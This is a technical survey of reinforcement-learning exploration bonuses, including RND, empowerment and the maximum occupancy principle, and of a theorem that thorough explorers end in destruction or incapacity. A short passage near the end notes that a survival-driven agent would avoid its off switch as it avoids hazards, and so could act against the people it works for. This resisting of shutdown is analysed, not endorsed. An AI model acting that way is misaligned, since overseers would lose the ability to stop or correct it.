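VIME, a 2016 method by Rein Houthooft and colleagues, computes this bonus with a neural network that holds a probability distribution over each of its weights. Caron and colleagues later proved that the bonus tends to zero as data accumulate, provided that the noise is Gaussian and the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. The value of each policy then converges to its value under the extrinsic reward alone, so the bonus does not permanently distort the task. A bonus based on prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy environment. However,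 the proof concerns the long run, and the bonus is largest early in training, when the agent knows least about what might damage it.

Exact information gain is expensive to compute, and the agent can only compute it after it has seen the outcome. A cheaper method is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Caron and colleagues show that, for such an ensemble, the expected information gain of an action equals

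H[average prediction] − average H[prediction],

where H is Shannon entropy. Take two networks that predict whether a door will open. If one is certain that it will and the other is certain that it won't, their average is fifty-fifty, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction has an entropy of zero. The expected gain is 1 bit. If both networks predict a fair coin, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, and the expected gain is zero.

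This works only if the networks have learned the noise correctly. In Hou and colleagues' test, an agent rewarded for disagreement among networks covered 91% of the bins without noise and 61% with it. The noise cut coverage by about a third, a much smaller loss than ICM's.

Empowerment rewards influence over the future, and it is the odd one out here because it need not fade as a place becomes familiar. Its usual definition is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it then observes. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a single action it is

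I(a; s′) = H(s′) − H(s′ | a).

A robot in the middle of a room can reach four different squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of its moves run into walls and leave it where it is. That leaves three possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A robot wedged under a table, whose moves change nothing, has zero empowerment. Static on a television doesn't add to empowerment unless the robot's actions affect the pattern.

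### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues wanted a bonus that was cheap to compute and did not reward randomness. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The agent trains the predictor network f̂ to produce the same numbers for the observations it has collected. The bonus is the predictor's error:

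i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's outputs are meaningless. The method works because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs similar to those in its training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The more examples the predictor had seen, the smaller the error. The test also showed that ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible input, which would have made the bonus vanish even in new places.

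When a doorway leads unpredictably to one of two rooms, a forward-prediction model is trained to predict which room the agent will see next. The predictor in random network distillation (RND) instead receives the observation the agent actually gets, and that observation fully determines the correct output. Once the agent has seen both rooms many times, it gets little bonus for entering either one, even if the next room is still unpredictable.

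This argument applies to randomness that picks among a few familiar outcomes, such as a coin toss or a doorway. Television static is harder because almost every pattern is new, so the error falls only if the predictor learns to match the target on static in general. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) note in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that RND can keep giving random observations high novelty scores. In Hou and colleagues' car task, RND covered 45.5% of the bins without noise and 28.0% with it. RND therefore only partly avoids the problem with television static, and Hou and colleagues still call the general problem open.

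Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, an idea from the early 1990s. The bonus is the amount by which the model's error has fallen since its last update, measured on a logarithmic scale. Updating the model doesn't make it any better at predicting static, so the agent gets no bonus for watching it. Burda and colleagues had considered this approach and judged it too hard to scale. Hou and colleagues use a second network to estimate how large the previous model's error would have been, so the agent need not keep the old model. When they added noise, coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%, the smallest loss of the seven methods. Without noise, however, four of the other six methods had higher coverage.

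### RND's scores and what has surpassed them

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards. In most experiments the agent played 128 copies of a game in parallel, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. These were the average scores at the end of training in 2018:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-prediction bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
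| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The result on *Montezuma's Revenge* made RND well known. The best earlier score that Burda and colleagues cite for the game was 3,700, and they believed theirs was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent rewarded only with the bonus still found more than half of the rooms. Results on the other games were more mixed. RND did no better than an agent without a bonus on *Solaris* and *Pitfall!*, and only slightly better on *Gravitar*.

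The RND agent also rarely finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over a long time.

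Later methods have far exceeded these scores. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, traced part of RND's weakness to its target network. The random target gave clearly different outputs for different rooms but very similar ones for different situations in the same room, so the predictor soon matched it everywhere and the bonus faded. They trained the target too, so that it learned to tell similar images apart. Their best variant reached an average top score of 14,973 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 6,689 for RND in the same set-up, and completed the first level.

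Mhammedi and Cohan reached an average score of 196,312 in 2026. In their comparison, the best earlier method, Go-Explore, scored 43,791, and the best method that uses a bonus as a reward scored about 14,500. Their algorithm keeps RND's error but doesn't use it as a reward. It runs many copies of the game, each taking largely random actions for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, the algorithm replaces it with a clone of the surviving copy that has the most points, using RND's error to break ties. The search failed without this novelty measure. A second phase then trains a policy on the best routes found.

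This search depends on saving and restoring the game at will, which Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge is often impractical with physical systems. It also depends on someone defining failure in advance, which was mainly the loss of a life in the Atari games and flipping over for a simulated four-legged robot. The score is therefore evidence that novelty works when combined with a failure signal and unlimited second chances. RND had no separate failure signal, but its reward had a form of second chance built in.

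### When the game is over

An agent chooses its actions by their return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. In a game the return normally stops at "game over", so an agent that dies gets nothing more. Burda and colleagues kept this rule for points but made the intrinsic return, which sums the curiosity bonuses, non-episodic, so that it carries on into the next game. An agent that dies then loses only the time it needs to play its way back to somewhere interesting.

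Suppose playing safe is worth 5 units of future bonus, while a difficult jump has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a secret room worth 30. If the jump fails, the game ends. The jump is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 under an episodic return, so the agent plays safe. If the return instead continues into the next game, and a fresh start is worth 4, the jump is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so the agent jumps. The jump is just as likely to kill the agent as before, but dying now loses it only 1 unit relative to playing safe, instead of 5.

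Burda and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. They argue that in a simulated environment the intrinsic return should reflect every new state the agent could still find, whether in the current game or a later one. They add that this is closer to how people play. In their example, a player named Alice attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a room she suspects is there. If a game over reduced her future return to zero, she might become too cautious to try, even though she would lose only the time spent replaying parts she already knows. They also cite an earlier argument that an episodic bonus can leak information about the task to the agent, which would spoil a test of pure curiosity.

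In "Exploration by Random Network Distillation", which tested agents on the game Montezuma's Revenge, the return from curiosity bonuses continues past the agent's death, but the return from points stops there. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent learns separate estimates of the two returns and adds them together. When agents were trained without points, those whose curiosity return continued past death explored more rooms than those whose return stopped there. When points counted too, they still found more rooms, but their average scores were about the same.

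The argument holds for a game that restarts itself, which makes the environment ergodic. If a designer reused this non-episodic return for a physical robot, the calculation would omit most of the damage from a fall downstairs. Burda and colleagues also saw their trained agent linger near dangerous objects, though they did not attribute this to the non-episodic return.

### Bonuses that miss the most informative choice

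The policy that earns the largest bonus may not be the one that learns the most, even when nothing can break. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues showed this for several standard bonuses in one small environment. The environment contains an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action commits it to one of two modes, inspecting or playing. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display in front of it stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows digits, which the agent chooses with its buttons, and random colours. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it learns nothing by watching it. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

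Inspection is strictly more informative than playing, because anyone with the record of an agent that inspected can reconstruct what it would have seen by playing. They can copy the alarm observations and generate the display's output from the known rule. They cannot work out what inspection would have revealed from the record of an agent that played, since after any finite silence the alarm may still ring later.

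Several bonuses nevertheless favour playing:

- **Pseudo-counts.** The display produces four different symbols, while an agent that inspects sees almost nothing but zeros. Over a long run of H steps, the bonuses add up to about 3.7√H if the agent plays and varies its button presses, and about 2√H if it inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove that every best policy skips inspection for any run of at least 64 steps.
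- **Surprise.** This bonus is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. The random colour earns an average of 1 bit each time the display changes, and it never stops doing so. The agent prefers playing for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment.** The buttons control the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is on. Inspection switches the display off and gives up that control.

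The preference for surprise is another example of the noisy TV problem, even with a perfect model of the noise. The other two results have different causes. A count bonus rewards variety and empowerment rewards control, and in this case neither variety nor control is related to the unknown fact.

Information gain does better, favouring inspection for every finite run and every discount factor below 1. It fails only if the agent sums its gains over an infinite run without discounting. All policies then tie at 2 bits, because even an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain. When there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability, the undiscounted total is higher for any policy that can learn strictly more.

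How a bonus measures learning also affects what the agent chooses to learn. In another example, the agent can discover either four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. But if the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, each of the three small steps earns 1, for a total of 3, while the single large step earns only 1.875. The agent then earns more by learning three bits than by learning all four.

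Viteri and colleagues built these environments to separate reward from information, so the results do not show how often the two differ in practice. The results, like the one on state entropy, apply to finished policies and not to what an agent may learn during training. Viteri and colleagues did not analyse the RND bonus. They constructed a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but proved that no general algorithm can compute such a score for every policy.

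## Whether the objectives themselves discourage harm

State entropy, H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s), has one term for each state, and each term depends only on d(s), the share of time the agent spends there. Renaming the states therefore reorders the terms without changing the entropy of any policy. A robot that spends 10% of its time in a fire and 1% beside it scores the same as one that spends 1% in the fire and 10% beside it, if their other shares are equal.

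State entropy depends on how the states connect, because the connections determine which distributions the agent can produce. A hazard therefore affects the entropy if it traps the agent, but counts like any other state if the agent can enter and leave freely.

### A hazard the agent can leave

Suppose there are ten states, one of them hazardous, and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. These are the highest entropies it can reach over 1,000 steps:

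| Policy | Steps in the hazard | Steps in each safe state | State entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | 100 | 100 | 2.303 |
| At most 20 steps in the hazard | 20 | about 109 | 2.251 |
| Full avoidance | 0 | about 111 | 2.197 |

Without a limit, the best policy spends 100 steps in the hazard. Avoiding it altogether would lower the entropy by only 0.105 nats, less than 5% of the maximum. With n states the loss is log n − log(n − 1), or roughly 1/n, so with a thousand states it is about 0.001 nats. A designer who can identify the hazard can therefore rule it out with little loss of coverage, which helps algorithms that enforce a cost limit. Without such a limit, the objective still favors entering the hazard for this small gain. The first few visits raise the entropy most, because the reward −log d(s) is largest where d(s) is close to zero. The first 20 steps in the hazard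 bring about half of the 0.105 nats, and the next 80 bring the rest.

Count bonuses have a similar effect. If the robot has entered an ordinary room 10,000 times and the top of the stairs four times, the bonus 1/√n(s) is 0.01 in the room and 0.5 at the stairs. The count may be low because the robot has learned to avoid the stairs, but the formula treats avoided places like undiscovered ones. A penalty can outweigh the bonus, though not immediately. If each visit to the stairs carries a penalty of 0.3 and the robot no longer receives any reward elsewhere in the building, it still gains from each of its first 11 visits, since 1/√11 is just above 0.3. With a penalty of 0.1, the bonus takes 100 visits to fall to the same level.

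### A hazard that ends exploration

Death is different because a dead agent cannot visit any more states. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and a living agent can reach a new state at every step. If the agent survives, it visits 100 distinct states and its state entropy is log 100, or 4.61 nats. If it visits ten states and spends the remaining 90 steps dead, each of those ten states has a 1% share of the episode and death has 90%, so the state entropy is only about 0.56 nats. An agent that maximizes state entropy therefore has a reason to avoid an early death, even without an explicit penalty for dying.

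The same reasoning does not rule out a late death, because being dead counts as a state. Suppose the hazard in the ten-state example is absorbing. The agent can divide its first 900 steps evenly among the nine safe states and enter the hazard with 100 steps left. It then has spent 100 steps in each state and reaches the maximum entropy of 2.303 nats, while an agent that never dies gets at most 2.197. With the discounted distribution that Hazan and colleagues use and γ = 0.99, the best time to die is around step 229, when a tenth of the total weight remains.

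The result also depends on what happens after death. If the agent returns to its starting state whenever it dies, 100 steps might consist of ten lives of ten steps each. If it visits nine new states in each life, its state entropy is 4.37 nats. This is only 0.23 nats less than if it had visited 100 different states without dying, because the only state it repeats is the starting state. With a curiosity bonus, a non-episodic return also reduces the penalty for dying, since the agent can keep collecting the bonus after it dies.

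The survival argument holds only if the designer represents death as a lasting state and the agent would lose a long future by dying. Many simulators instead restart the agent automatically after it dies.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, made the survival effect part of a general theory of behaviour. Their maximum occupancy principle (MOP) holds that animals and artificial agents act to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and states open. On this view an animal looks for food because it has to eat in order to keep moving. The value of a state s is

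V(s) = E Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)].

The first term is policy entropy. The second, which can be called transition entropy, is the uncertainty about the next state after the agent acts. Neither is the state entropy that the maximum-entropy methods use. Transition entropy is zero in a deterministic environment. In an open space without hazards, the best MOP policy is a random walk, like the coin-tossing robot's in the corridor.

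In MOP, a dead agent has only one available action, staying dead, and the outcome is certain. Action and state entropy are therefore zero at every later step, so being dead has a value of zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that the framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Dying late brings no benefit either, because MOP does not reward reaching the dead state.

The strength of this effect depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With α = 1 and β = 0 in a deterministic environment, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)), where s′ is the state it leads to. For example, a robot at the top of the stairs might have four moves, three leading to open floor, where it will always have four safe moves, and one leading to a fatal fall. The open floor has a value of log 4/(1 − γ). A robot choosing at random would fall one time in four.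 Under the best policy, the robot chooses the fall with a probability of 1 in 13 when γ = 0.5 and about 1 in 786,000 when γ = 0.9.

The probability never reaches zero, however, because the formula assigns some probability to every available action. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) describes MOP as "explicitly excluding transitions to terminal states", but that is true only if the designer removes the fatal actions from the available actions.

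Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested MOP in several simulations. In a building with four rooms and a little food in each, the agent lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. A MOP agent visited all four rooms and went straight to the food when its energy was low, while a random walker died before seeing much of the building. In another test, the agent moved a cart with a pole on top and died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees. The MOP agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, while an agent rewarded for each step it survived held it almost upright. The researchers gave the reward-driven agents enough random actions to match the MOP agents' average lifetime, so the comparison shows that MOP agents behave with more variety over the same lifespan, but not whether they are safer.

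In these experiments β was usually zero. A positive β attracts the agent to places where its actions have unpredictable results. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made half of the cart's track unreliable, agents with a higher β spent more time on that half, which could shorten their lives considerably. In the building with four rooms, an agent that looked further ahead spent less time in a noisy room, because it could not count on finding food there.

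The agents in the building and on the track also knew from the start which moves were fatal, because their policies were calculated for an environment that was already known. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn by trial and error, so it could find out which movements made it fall only by falling. MOP does not ensure that an agent gathers such knowledge efficiently. Viteri and colleagues constructed a five-state environment in which one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. When they considered policies that depend only on the current state and weighted the two entropies equally, every optimal MOP policy had only a 1/3 chance of learning the fact.

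### What counts as being dead

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that MOP agents avoid death only because their designers have modelled it as a state of zero entropy. Physically, the matter in a dying body becomes more disordered, so Kiefer argues that death "ought to be attractive" to an agent that seeks entropy. The agent avoids death only because the model separates the agent and its set of actions from the environment.

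This objection applies to transition entropy but much less to policy entropy. A wrecked agent chooses no actions, however disordered its parts are, so its value is still zero when β = 0. When β is positive, any randomness in the state after the agent's death raises the value of being dead above zero. That randomness can come from the agent's remains or from anything else the state includes, such as the position of an animal wandering about the room.

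Policy entropy has a similar weakness, which *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) demonstrates with a cliff in a small grid world. The agent maximizes reward plus α times its policy entropy. In one version, a fence blocks the moves that lead over the edge. An agent beside the cliff has three moves instead of four, which lowers its maximum policy entropy from log 4 to log 3, so it takes a wider path around the cliff as α increases. In the other version there is no fence, and an agent that has fallen can still choose among all four moves, although none of them gets it out. Falling therefore doesn't lower its maximum policy entropy, and the designer has to add a penalty for it.

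Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes fatal moves as unlikely as the designer wants, but never impossible. An agent that always takes its most probable action is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. For any fixed penalty, however, raising the entropy weight α far enough makes the agent less safe, even though entropy protects it when fatal moves are blocked outright.

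They also trained a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot with penalties in place, then disturbed their movements with random noise. Agents trained with a higher α avoided failure under stronger noise, though the hopping robot sometimes did so by standing still. This is good evidence that policy entropy can add a safety margin when the designer has already specified what counts as failure.

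*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended MOP to agents that cannot see everything relevant. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners and could tell whether a source was full only by going there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of every state with zero energy to zero. If the objective includes only policy entropy, this follows from the formula, since a state with a single action that leads back to itself must satisfy V = γV. If it also includes transition entropy, the zero value can be a further assumption, because the food may keep changing after the agent has starved.

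They compared MOP with active inference, a theory in which agents seek outcomes they prefer and observations that reduce their uncertainty. The active inference agent had an explicit preference against running out of energy, and a setting controlled how strictly it followed its objective. Raising this setting lengthened its life but reduced the entropy of its positions from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, because it stayed near one food source. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the MOP agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. MOP therefore combined survival with exploration better in this small environment, but stricter settings kept the active inference agent alive longer.

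### Seeking familiar states

A more direct way to discourage accidents is to reverse the reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues, in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for states that resemble those it has already seen in the same episode:

r(s) = log p(s),

where p is a density model that the agent updates at every step. This is the reward −log d(s) of the maximum-entropy methods with the sign changed and the history limited to one episode. The idea is that accidents usually put an agent in unfamiliar situations, since a car can crash in many ways but drives normally in only a few.

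In a small version of *Tetris*, the trained agent played almost perfectly and stopped dying, without any reward for points. In a scene from the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human figure learned to brace itself when it started at the edge of a cliff, and to jump forward to stay on a treadmill. Berseth and colleagues also trained agents with two curiosity bonuses, ICM and RND. In *Tetris*, these agents built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their play got worse. Novelty-seeking human figures jumped off the cliff and rolled about on the treadmill, falling in many different ways.

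The survival argument fails for these falls because a falling or rolling body keeps entering new positions, which gave the agents new experience. The evidence comes from a few tasks that Berseth and colleagues chose for their constant disturbances, with three training runs per method for the human figures and five for the games. Adding the ICM bonus to SMiRL improved walking on the treadmill, so curiosity did not make the agent less stable when a second reward favoured familiar states.

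SMiRL depends on disturbances to give the agent a reason to act. In a quiet room, an agent could make its surroundings familiar by doing nothing. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe the related "dark room" paradox, in which a person who wants only to remain close to a desired bodily state stays forever in a dark room with food and water. Familiar states can also be harmful. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs sees much the same thing at every time step, so the scene becomes more familiar the longer it lies there.

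Whether stopping the rewards at death discourages dying depends on the sign of the reward. In *Tetris*, the SMiRL reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive. If the rewards stopped at death, an agent could improve its total by dying early. Berseth and colleagues avoided this by clearing the board after a death and letting the episode continue with the same history. A count bonus is always positive, so stopping the rewards at death would make the agent more careful.

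### Empowerment as a safeguard

Empowerment is zero for a robot that is dead or completely stuck. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposes using it as a safety filter. The robot would pay a penalty for any step into a state of low empowerment, from which it probably could not recover, so the designer would not have to list each danger. Rifel plans to start training with a high penalty and relax it once the robot has basic safe skills, testing first on a pendulum and then on a robot arm that must keep out of certain zones. The proposal gives expected results but no measurements.

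Simulations lend this some support. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent maximizing empowerment kept the pole on its cart close to upright, where small pushes give the most control. In the building with four rooms, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

The designer has to choose how many steps ahead to measure, and an agent that looks five steps ahead cannot detect a trap that closes on the sixth. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because five possible actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps but nearly ten million sequences of ten. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote kept to five steps for this reason, and their empowerment agent explored only the area around one food source.

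### Damage that leaves options open

These survival effects all depend on the agent's own future, so they only partly discourage recoverable damage. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 gets stuck under a table and someone frees it after ten steps. Under MOP, it loses just under 10% of the value of an open floor. The sooner people free it, the less reason it has to avoid getting stuck, and it has no reason to avoid a dent that doesn't restrict its movements.

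The objectives also don't discourage gradual wear. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing the entropy of actions and states would favour jerky limb movements, which can damage joints and ligaments. They suggest that muscle pain and fatigue evolved as warnings before such damage becomes severe. A robot's designer would have to add a similar signal, such as a penalty for strain on its motors.

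Harm to the surroundings can even raise the score. Suppose a robot can reach 100 squares in a room with a vase, and the state records whether the vase is whole. If the robot leaves the vase alone, the maximum state entropy is log 100, or 4.61 nats. If it covers the room evenly, breaks the vase halfway through the episode and covers the room again, it visits 200 states equally often and reaches log 200, or 5.30 nats. With nine breakable objects, it could break them one at a time in the same way and reach log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. Leaving the vase's condition out of the state removes this incentive, but the objective still doesn't discourage breaking the vase.

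Empowerment can have the same effect. Suppose a robot is in a corner where one of the two walls is made of glass. Breaking through the glass raises its empowerment from about 1.6 bits to 2, so a filter that penalizes low empowerment would not penalize the damage. *Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* reports that MOP agents in navigation tasks were drawn to objects they could play with or use as tools to reach more space. These agents avoided terminal states, but an agent can break a vase without harming itself.

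Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found conditions under which a MOP agent gave another creature more freedom. Their agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet, while the agent itself could pass through the fence. With β, the weight on transition entropy, set to 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because operating the lever gave it more actions to choose from, and the pet spent most of its time confined to one side. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. It requires the designer to include the pet's position in the state and to set β high enough, and the same weight drew agents to dangerous, unpredictable places in the other experiments. The objective also rewards unpredictable movement without taking account of the pet's welfare, so a pet running about in panic would score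 as well as a contented one.

A drive to survive can bring an agent into conflict with people. If being switched off is an absorbing state, a MOP agent has the same reason to avoid the off switch as to avoid the stairs. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* examines a related conflict in agents that act on someone's behalf and must stop when their resources run out. The threat of being stopped changes which risks the agent prefers, so its choices can depart from what the person it works for wants if that person does not face the same threat.

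## A proof that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that one kind of thorough learner cannot safely find out what would destroy it, even if it has a reason to survive. This learner is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. If its environment keeps giving it ways to destroy itself, it will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to. The theorem also covers damage to the environment, but few exploration methods in practical use meet its conditions.

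### Optimality in every computable environment

In this setting the agent has only its history, the record of all its past actions, observations and rewards, and no list of states. The environment never restarts, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. An environment is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. This includes rules that change over time, such as one that rewards the agent for correctly saying whether the current step number is prime.

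The value of a policy π after the history h up to step t is the weighted average of its expected future rewards,

V^π(h) = (1/Γₜ) E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …],

where the γ's are discount weights and Γₜ is their sum from step t onwards. The value therefore also lies between 0 and 1. V\*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history.

A strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. Formally, V\*(h) − V^π(h), the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own, tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far tend to 0, so the agent may have lapses if they become rare enough. Suppose one button pays out two times in three and another one time in three. The strong standard requires the agent's probability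 of pressing the better button on each step to approach 1, while the weak standard requires only that the share of all presses on that button approach 1.

Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken counts as optimal if nothing it can still do would get it more reward.

### The theorem

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable chances to cause it, and the probability of success at each chance never falls below some fixed positive level. Formally, there must be a computable deterministic policy π_E, a set τ of histories that a program can recognize, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0. The histories in τ must occur infinitely often, and each time one does, following π_E for k steps must cause the event with a probability above ε. For example, a robot might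 keep returning to the top of the stairs, where each step forward has a 2% chance of wrecking it. Then τ could be "at the top of the stairs" and π_E "step forward", with k = 1 and ε = 0.01.

An event that fails this test has become inaccessible, but it may still be possible. If engineers padded the robot so well that the risk halved with every visit, its destruction would count as inaccessible even though the risk never reached zero.

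The theorem also assumes that there is no heaven, meaning the agent cannot permanently secure near-perfect rewards. Formally, the limit superior of V^π(h), the highest level the value keeps returning to, is below 1 with probability 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of the future it counts.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event E and any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent, E either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the histories in τ make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A robot that stands at the top of the stairs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gets infinitely many chances to fall, but not regular ones. It can avoid falling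 every time and still be weakly optimal, because these steps have no effect on its long-run average.

"The agent is destroyed" is one such event. Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or that a particular person who read the agent's history would very probably call it destroyed. "The vase is broken" is also an event, so the same agent eventually breaks the vase or permanently runs out of good opportunities to break it.

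They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction. They reason that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so losing them implies a great loss of capacity. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also doesn't suit a robot whose owner has permanently gated the stairs. Incapacity in this sense can therefore be harmless, and the theorem does not give the probability or timing of either destruction or incapacity.

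### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal robot returns to the top of the stairs infinitely many times but steps forward only seven times. A second environment could match the real one except that, after the eighth step forward, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every time step. A program could simulate this environment too, so the guarantee has to hold there. Because the robot never takes the eighth step, it has the same experience in both environments.

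In the second environment, the best achievable value at the top of the stairs is 1. The robot's own value stays below 1 because there is no heaven in the real environment. If it is 0.6, the robot falls short by 0.4 on every visit, and this persistent gap contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number in place of seven, so the robot must step forward infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument by induction to any computable plan of any finite length, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

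If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, the robot survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

An agent must investigate whether there is a heaven behind the eighth step even if it considers this absurdly unlikely, because the guarantee covers every computable environment. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never ruled out that he was missing something.

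### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents with such guarantees. The first uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. This agent is weakly optimal. The second, BayesExp, is also weakly optimal, and it explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The third, Inq, comes from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three authors. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, and it is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded. All three agents try everything even where there is a heaven.

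So even exploration by information gain, which ignores pure noise, can lead to destruction. This is true even though Inq's probability of exploring tends to zero. If a robot steps forward on its n-th visit to the stairs with probability 1/n, independently each time, that probability also tends to zero, but the robot still steps forward infinitely often. If the probability is 1/n², it steps forward only about 1.6 times in total, on average. An agent whose exploration fades that quickly may well survive, but it can't have the guarantee.

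The entropy and curiosity methods in the earlier sections have no such guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues note that even an agent that acts randomly with probability 1/t at step t can miss something that appears only once every 2ᵗ steps.

In a simulation with a fixed, finite set of states, a learner doesn't have to try each action forever, because a limited number of attempts gives a good estimate of the action's effects. If the simulation restarts after every failure, as *Montezuma's Revenge* did for the RND agents, the agent can lose thousands of lives without lasting harm. Without restarts, a single attempt may destroy the agent, even in a finite environment.

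The second half of the proof also applies to agents that are not asymptotically optimal. It requires only that the agent keeps returning to the hazard and that its chance of taking the fatal action doesn't shrink too fast. For example, a robot following the maximum occupancy principle is not asymptotically optimal, and it chose the fatal fall about once in 786,000 decisions when γ = 0.9. If it returned to the stairs forever, it would fall with probability 1, after about 786,000 visits on average, though a real robot would probably wear out before then.

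### Whether the standard is at fault

One objection is that the theorem's result comes from an unreasonable standard of optimality and has little to do with curiosity. Leike and Hutter argued against the standard five years before the theorem, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They pointed out that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap, and that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs* (2017), advised readers to take asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for the same reasons. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the trap problem as one reason researchers usually assume ergodicity.

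Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and they use the theorem to argue for giving up the standard. What should replace it remains in dispute. In the comments on Cohen's post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a reader objected that "every computable environment" includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which nobody needs to prepare for. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

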